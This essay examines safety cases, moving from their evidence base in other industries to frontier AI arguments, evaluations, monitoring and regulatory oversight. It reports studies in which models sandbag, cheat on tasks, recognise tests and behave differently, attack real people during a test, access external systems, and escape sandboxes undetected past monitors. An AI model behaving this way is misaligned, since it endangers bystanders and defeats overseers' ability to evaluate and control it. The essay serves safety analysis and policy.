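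The same problem affects the NASA-sponsored work of David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. Their *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017) draws on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues list the seven claims that it identified:

- Assurance cases are successful where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
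- They improve the allocation of responsibility.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They address modern problems of certification.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They provide a practical way to show due diligence.

None of these is the claim that fewer people get hurt. The claim about success comes closest, but a supporter could explain any failure by saying the case was not suitable. Several of the others could be true even if the safety case had no effect on safety, since a company can organise its information well and prove its diligence while running a dangerous plant.

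Sujan and colleagues, who studied six industries to ask whether healthcare providers should write safety cases, also complained of a lack of empirical evaluation. They suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. This seems sensible while there is so little evidence. A hospital that writes a case to learn about its own risks can benefit even if the case would not convince an outsider, and it has less reason to hide what it finds.

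### The studies that Habli and colleagues propose

Habli and colleagues say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Besides literature reviews and interviews, they find mainly accounts of successful large projects that used safety cases, and they describe these accounts as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They don't conclude that safety cases fail, and most other safety activities have no better evidence behind them. Better evidence is hard to gather because few safety cases are public, companies cannot easily share data, and nobody can readily pay for two safety programmes on the same aircraft to compare them.

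They also think studies should compare safety cases with a rival method, rather than ask whether safety cases have any effect, because a company could have spent the same money on more testing or a better design. A study should also test an explanation of how each method is supposed to improve safety. One such explanation is that writing the argument exposes contradictions, which the safety engineers report to the designers, who then change the design. Researchers could check whether each step happens, and might find, for instance, that designers ignore the reports unless they respect the person who wrote them.

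Their example compares three approaches for aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood and controlled the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety incidents caused by the software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer and more rigorous argument might make almost no difference to conventional braking software, but might reduce incidents with software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. This would fit the view that safety cases help most where engineers have little established practice to follow.

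Counting incidents would be the hardest part. If two methods were equally good and 15 incidents were split between them at random, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time. So even if one method halved the number of incidents, from ten to five, researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance. They would need many more incidents, or would have to rely on the intermediate results, which matter only if better understanding leads to fewer accidents.

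Habli and colleagues accept that the full study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. They think case studies, in which researchers closely observe one project in its normal setting, are more practical. Case studies can show whether engineers change a design because of the argument or write the argument after every decision has been made, but they cannot measure how many accidents a safety case prevents. No study published since 2021 appears to compare safety cases with a rival method on real systems. The interviews by Diemert and colleagues in 2024 added to what is known about how practitioners gain confidence in a case, but not about whether the systems became safer.

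## Safety cases for frontier AI models

In 2024 researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their main justification was that other industries already used the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this reasoning works only if useful techniques from those industries carry over along with the name. Nobody has measured how much safety cases help even in those industries, so the proposal has to be judged largely on what an argument about an AI model's safety would contain.

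### Why a model is harder to argue about than a pump

A safety case covers a given application in a given environment. An infusion pump has a specific application and environment, but a chatbot's application is whatever its users ask for. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case for what they take to be the typical setting, in which many people use the model in an open-ended way. An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of researchers' views, concludes that one model would need many safety cases, each requiring a lot of work.

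A reviewer can compare a pump's software with a specification, but nobody writes down what a frontier AI model should do with each input. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text and then adjust it. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which people cannot yet interpret well enough to predict what the model will do.

Operating history adds little to a safety case for a frontier model, because the hazard is often an ability that earlier models lacked. For example, years without an AI-enabled attack on a power grid are weak evidence about the first model that could carry one out. Developers also release new versions within months, sometimes weeks, so any operating record soon applies to an older model.

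People also deliberately try to make AI models cause harm. Engineers have usually handled deliberate attacks in separate security cases, and Feakins and colleagues note that efforts to combine the fields of safety and security have run into practical difficulties. AI developers can't keep the two separate, because misuse is one of the main hazards.

### Unable, prevented or trusted

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) grouped the possible arguments by why a catastrophe would not happen. They used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer would argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, during a fixed "deployment window", and would need a new assessment to extend the window.

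| Argument | Claim | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | Testers are about as good as attackers at finding ways to cause harm; the model fails at the tasks those ways require, even after training on them; it will go on failing throughout the window |
| Control | The model might be able to, but safeguards prevent it | Neither users nor the model can get round the safeguards, even with the best strategy available to them |
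| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will not | Tests of its behaviour are reliable and varied, and it will behave the same way in use |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this table as models became more capable. Inability is the simplest argument because it holds whatever the model or its user intends. A developer arguing that a model is trustworthy has to rule out rare failures. Suppose a model behaves disastrously in one conversation in a million. A test of 100,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing this, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. Clymer adds in the survey that one failure could lead to others, because a copy of the model that became hostile after encountering some argument could repeat it to other copies.

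A fourth category, deference, is for models too complex for people to assess. Trusted AI advisers would vouch for a new system, which might later vouch for a stronger one. Clymer thinks a chain like this could justify more than 90% confidence in a superintelligent system, but acknowledges that many people disagree. Small doubts add up here too, since 20 independent steps at 99% confidence each would leave 82% confidence in the whole chain.

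### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for hacking. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and published the template that November. Simplified, the argument is:

- Claim: The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
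  - Argument step: consider new and conventional kinds of attack separately.
  - Subclaim: New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk.
    - Evidence: monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.
  - Subclaim: Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk.
    - Argument step: consider each risk model in turn.
    - Subclaim: The developer has chosen the right risk models.
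      - Evidence: risk analysis by outside experts.
    - Subclaim: The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a more skilled attacker on critical national infrastructure.
      - Subclaim: Scores on the proxy tasks stay below the danger threshold.
        - Evidence: evaluation results and an independent review of them.
      - Subclaim: The tasks and thresholds are adequate.
        - Evidence: experiments with people of different skill levels; expert opinion.
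      - Subclaim: The testers drew out the model's full ability.
        - Evidence: records of how they did it, and results after further training.

The top claim covers only hacking. A full case would add claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. It would also need to claim that the list of dangers is complete and that risks acceptable individually are acceptable together.

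The first split covers every attack, since each is either conventional or new. Nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has imagined, so for new attacks the developer undertakes to notice one and respond, which is not really an inability argument. Feakins and colleagues object that this claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. That argument is needed because a good emergency plan does not show that the risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two defeaters: the harm may come faster than the response, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its model. A developer that has let people download the model cannot withdraw it at all.

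A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, because an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This assumes that people and AI models find the same things hard. Reading a million lines of code to find one mistake is exhausting for a person but may be routine for an AI model. The template also focuses on AI making attackers more skilled, and leaves for later work the possibilities that AI makes attacks more frequent or carries them out without a human in charge.

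Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, where the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests discovering flaws and the other tests exploiting them. Human performance sets the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts solve 3 of 40 challenges using only a search engine, and cybersecurity apprentices solve 12. If non-experts solve 12 with the model's help, the claim is false. However, volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to pick challenges that the model fails.

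The evaluators can then test the model by watching people work with it or by letting it work alone as an agent. The second method covers the case of a skilled attacker who builds an automated tool around the model. Failures in a small number of attempts prove little. If ten attempts all fail, evaluators can rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 5% and attempts were independent, an attacker who ran the agent 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

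Low scores also support the top claim only if the testers brought out the model's full abilities. They may have written poor prompts, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, software tools and training until further effort brings little gain. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), AISI has since found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but it had no evidence that they do so spontaneously. Further training on correct answers is a partial check, since a sandbagging model should find it hard to resist. But the training can fail for reasons other than sandbagging, and a foreign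 intelligence service may have better training examples than the testers do.

The claim that testers drew out the model's full ability is the weakest step. It covers prompts, tools and training methods that nobody has tried, including some that nobody has invented. After release, many people try them, and a single success refutes the claim. A lower danger threshold leaves a margin for some improvement, but nobody knows how large the margin needs to be. The template also assumes, without support, that poor testing and sandbagging are the only ways to miss an ability. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases in general, and it weakens this step more than any other.

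### When the model can do it

An inability argument fails once the model has the ability, however good the testing is. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The template tests these two abilities separately.

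AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to break into. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A safety case that relied on the model failing to complete the second range would have gone out of date about a month after the model's announcement.

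When Anthropic restricted access, its argument became a control argument, in which the reason to expect no catastrophe was the limit on who could use the model. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, which made a different control argument possible. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

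In August, OpenAI's models reached the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's own safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case written for a release decision would have come too late for this incident. The cyber template is written for release decisions, although Goemans and colleagues expected stronger models to need cases for training decisions too.

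Safeguards have improved, but they do not yet make a model as safe as one that lacks dangerous capabilities. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A delay of several hours may deter a casual user but would hardly deter a criminal group. Clymer is more optimistic about the best safeguards, pointing out that Anthropic's withstood thousands of hours of attempts by fairly skilled contractors and that the company can monitor black markets for jailbreaks the contractors missed.

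### Models that suspect a test

A different problem for trustworthiness arguments is that models may recognise when they are being tested. In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

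The possibility that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test is an undercutting defeater. The test results may be accurate, but they would not justify inferring good behaviour in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trustworthy model passes 99% of runs and an untrustworthy one that suspects nothing passes 60%. On the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby use, where 1 is strong and 0 is worthless, a pass then scores 0.25. If the untrustworthy model instead suspects a test in 96% of runs, and always behaves well when it does, it passes 98.4% of runs. The score then drops to 0.003, and running the same test a thousand more times would barely help.

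The evidence is mixed on whether models that consider the possibility of a test act differently because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave better when they suspect a test would be expected to do better there. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

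An informal experiment provides similar evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could cheat on, with or without an opening statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The statement cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. Still, developers making an inability or trustworthiness argument can't safely reuse their assumptions about testing from the previous model.

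Awareness of testing has appeared in models from more than one company and country. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. A developer who relies on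 a model's passed tests cannot dismiss its failed ones by saying that the model knew it was being tested.

Evaluators can also look for evidence inside the model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of transgressing. Such evidence doesn't depend on the model's actions or written output, but a safety case that uses it needs a separate claim that the analysis would detect this awareness even in a model that hid it well.

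### Arguing from the whole life of the model

Feakins and colleagues think that most AI safety cases start too late, after the developer has finished the model. The developer then tests it and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing bad. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one of the checks. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards before training, record what they did about each one, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the model.

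Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some of it comes from the training text, which is too large to clean completely. The developer can then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add safeguards for the requests that get through, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Their sample argument in GSN has one branch for weapons and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A reviewer could then ask why the developer left certain texts in the training data, which the cyber template gives no reason to discuss.

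Their use of the ALARP principle works less well. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite, and they suggest ALARP to avoid this problem. But ALARP still requires somebody to estimate the harm. If a model had a 0.1% chance of killing a million people, removing that risk would be worth about £1.3 billion at the value HSE put on a death in its chemical plant example. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend £13 billion. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people instead, that amount drops to £134 million. Nobody knows how many deaths to assume, or whether 0.1% is right.

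They also criticise Clymer and colleagues for recommending "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because the original risk case was meant to replace the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. The objection is mostly about the name. Clymer and colleagues wanted to put an AI system "on trial" by having someone argue that it is dangerous, which is close to the countercase in Assurance 2.0.

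There is wide agreement that a safety case must be maintained after release. Clymer and colleagues recommended that auditors monitor whether each case still holds and withdraw certification if it does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further, arguing that tests before deployment can no longer be the centre of the argument. It proposes releasing models in stages, collecting live data, handling incidents and renewing the authorisation repeatedly. Published risk arguments already change quickly. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The clarification substantially narrowed the evidence, and readers can see the change because the company had put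 its original claim in writing.

Live monitoring also has limits. In another of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer who bases a safety case less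 on testing and more on monitoring therefore needs fresh evidence that the monitor works on each new model.

### Are rigorous cases premature?

*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives the most detailed argument that developers cannot yet make adequate safety cases. Greenblatt considers a safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts, which would have to show that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25%. If companies build such AI within four years, Greenblatt puts their chance of producing this safety case at under 20%.

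One obstacle is theft. The company would have to protect the model against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which Greenblatt thinks no AI company is likely to manage in time. The other is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims and waits for a chance to act. Even with unusually favorable evidence, Greenblatt might still put the chance of scheming at 3%. Safeguards or further evidence would then have to cut the resulting risk 13-fold to reach the target. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that safeguards cannot achieve even a tenfold cut without being too burdensome. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, but the company would first need to show that those systems were not sabotaging it.

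The percentages are one person's judgement, and the 0.25% target is Greenblatt's own choice. A case for a 5% risk would be easier to make, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably need the same security. The argument depends mainly on behavioural tests being unable to rule out scheming, not on the exact figures, and AISI's 2026 findings make that limitation more plausible. Even Clymer, who thinks companies could already make strong cases about some kinds of misuse, does not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from superhuman AI for at least five years. People learned to build safe boilers from explosions, but they could not learn from failures in the same way with a system that could take over.

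Greenblatt also worries that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe may bias them, and would rather they analysed the risk. Leveson raised the same objection to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that the objection applies to cases written to confirm a decision, and that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development.

The other reply is that an incomplete case still shows what is unknown. Goemans and colleagues accept that a full case for a frontier model is not feasible today and that some claims in their template may be false, but they expect even imperfect cases to make reasoning more rigorous and reveal exactly where people disagree. Clymer says that most of the value will come from clearer thinking. Clymer's own attempt to write a complete case drew attention to failures too rare for tests to catch, and to the possible remedy of using several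 different AI models that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

This argument supports writing a safety case more strongly than it supports relying on one. The Nimrod's safety case was also incomplete, and it did harm because people treated it as finished. A partial AI safety case has to show its gaps clearly, for instance by marking "the testers drew out the model's full ability" as unsupported in the main text rather than in an appendix, and somebody must be willing to act on those gaps. Greenblatt suspects that some researchers are building tests that would go into a safety case if the model passed but would not change anyone's decision if it failed. A developer could address that suspicion by writing down, before testing begins, which results would stop the release.

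## Who checks an AI developer's safety argument

As of December 2026, a frontier AI developer does not need any public authority in California, the European Union or the United Kingdom to accept its safety argument before it trains or releases a model. The developer's own managers do most of the checking, and outside evaluators do some of it on terms the developer agrees to.

### OpenAI's rules for its own training runs

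OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Hours before the paper came out, OpenAI had paused training of its newest models because of growing reports of AI agents getting into sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

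OpenAI does not claim its documents are full safety cases yet. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines are fairly specific all the same. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the documentation should cover three layers of protection:

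- Alignment training: people and automated tools review the training data and tune the graders, and AI agents find and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- Containment: engineers secure both the sandbox and the research systems it runs on, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. They store records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter later.
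- Monitoring: the system should miss few of the known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have a deadline for responding to priority alerts.

Once the argument is written, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. This is a small version of the countercase in Assurance 2.0, and it guards against confirmation bias better than asking the authors to be self-critical. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

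One doubtful reviewer is enough to stop a run, but the reviewers are not fully independent. IT之家 reports that the research leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety argument, and that this should count in their performance reviews. One of the reviewers may therefore be judging work they are responsible for, which British rules forbid offshore verifiers from doing. All the reviewers also work for a company that can fall behind its competitors whenever a run stops.

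Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the argument, and auditors should get enough access to verify it.

Two conditions can lead to a pause. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately activate a plan for pausing every run concerned. The first condition offers limited protection because somebody can acknowledge an alert without dealing with it. The second is more useful because it gives an unresolved defeater a practical consequence.

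After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to run experiments to find out how the misbehaviour developed, and to trace where the model's output went, for instance into another model's training data. Employees could ask to see the original records. The company would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect in September and expected to revise them. Because OpenAI sets these rules for itself, it can also relax them.

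### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has let outsiders criticise its safety arguments in public. The main critic is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. In its next report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research and development was also very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

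Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages. Anthropic rated the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as "low", up from "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

This part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) closely resembles a safety case. It has eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the kind of completeness claim that authors easily leave out. The claims carry qualifiers such as "somewhat likely", which Rushby wanted authors to restore. A list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

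Anthropic's report differs from a safety case in its conclusion and timing. Anthropic argued that the risk from a group of models was at a certain level, not that the models were acceptably safe for a given use. It had launched one of the main models, Mythos 5, two months before the report came out. The report could inform later decisions, but nobody had to accept it before that launch.

The claim that undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four subclaims, which concern experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. Two of the subclaims are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the four have to reinforce one another to support the stronger claim. A reviewer has to look for anything the four share, because they reinforce one another less if they depend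 on the same thing, as the pump tests all depended on one flow meter.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This is an argument from inability, which weakens with each more capable model. Most of Anthropic's eight claims are instead, in effect, arguments from trustworthiness and control, about how well aligned the models are and how well safeguards would contain them.

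Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is probably the most serious criticism, because a "low" rating is hardly evidence of safety if the method would give the same rating to a dangerous model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could test the reasoning but had to accept much of the evidence without verifying it. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments without altering any conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but when a company holds a veto, readers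 cannot know whether it would have allowed a more critical one.

Readers of the public risk report were also at a disadvantage because Anthropic had left out examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider could therefore have reasoned correctly and still come away with too favourable a view. A developer may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could help someone evade the monitoring, but then somebody outside the company has to see them.

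Reviewers need to check the evidence as well as the argument. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed, in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier. A reviewer who read only a description of how the classifier was supposed to work could not have found it.

METR has since gained more access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six of its staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, starting on 15 October, and they received company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

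On 5 November METR published the results of a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

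The reviewers' better access did not extend to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But they have to trust METR's account of what the redacted evidence showed, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

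### What public authorities can demand

Public authorities could in principle see the evidence that developers withhold from the public. Their powers in December 2026 vary widely.

| Jurisdiction | Must a developer submit a safety argument? | Who reads it? | Can anyone refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Not a full one. Large developers publish a yearly framework and summaries of their risk assessments | The public; state officials also receive summaries about internal use | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches |
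| European Union, under the AI Act | Developers that sign the code of practice submit a report justifying the risks of each covered model | The European Commission's AI Office | Not in advance, but the Commission can later demand changes or restrict the model |
| United Kingdom | No | AISI, if the developer cooperates | No |

According to Aesop Academy (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish an annual framework explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and giving government bodies the means to verify what they say. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

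A framework describes how a company manages risk in general, so a company can publish one without arguing that any particular model is acceptably safe. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both the Californian and the European rules. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight. Most of what OpenAI's September guidelines cover, such as whether to continue a training run, therefore remains a matter of company policy.

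The EU comes closer to requiring a safety case. Its code of practice is voluntary, but signing it creates a presumption that a developer complies with the AI Act. Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report, which must explain why the risks are acceptable. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating, and to revise them if later training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

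Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Developers do not need the Office's approval to release a model, so this system is closer to an American vehicle recall than to the acceptance of an offshore safety case.

Another problem, raised by Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, is that developers still choose most of the criteria in their own reports. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether the model was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successful completions. In an invented example, a model that completes 5 of 40 tasks and refuses 20 would score 63% by OpenAI's method, but 13% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI made the cautious choice, but the code left that choice to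 the company. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that every developer has to declare what it decided and why.

Britain will not let an oil platform start work without an accepted safety case, but it has no comparable law for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI is not a regulator. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic recently released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access to it.

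The committee lists ten gaps, including no independent verification of safety claims, no safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt a model. Its proposals include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This would be goal-based regulation, which Britain already uses for industrial hazards, and a safety case would be a natural way for a developer to show compliance. Enforcement would be harder than in the offshore industry, because American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models.

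### Proposals for reform and the burden of proof

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the legislation would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

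Anthropic had circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress a few weeks earlier. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The critic Nathan Calvin called this an enormously high bar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In a public reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

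The dispute is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. An offshore company must demonstrate that it has controlled its major hazards, and an inadequate demonstration is grounds for refusal. Under the leaked draft, the government would have had to prove the danger. In METR's October review, the reviewers thought that the risk was probably low, but that Anthropic's report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. That finding would be grounds for stopping the model if the developer had to prove safety to a high standard, but the model would go ahead if the government had to prove an imminent catastrophe. When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof may decide the outcome more often than the quality of the argument does.

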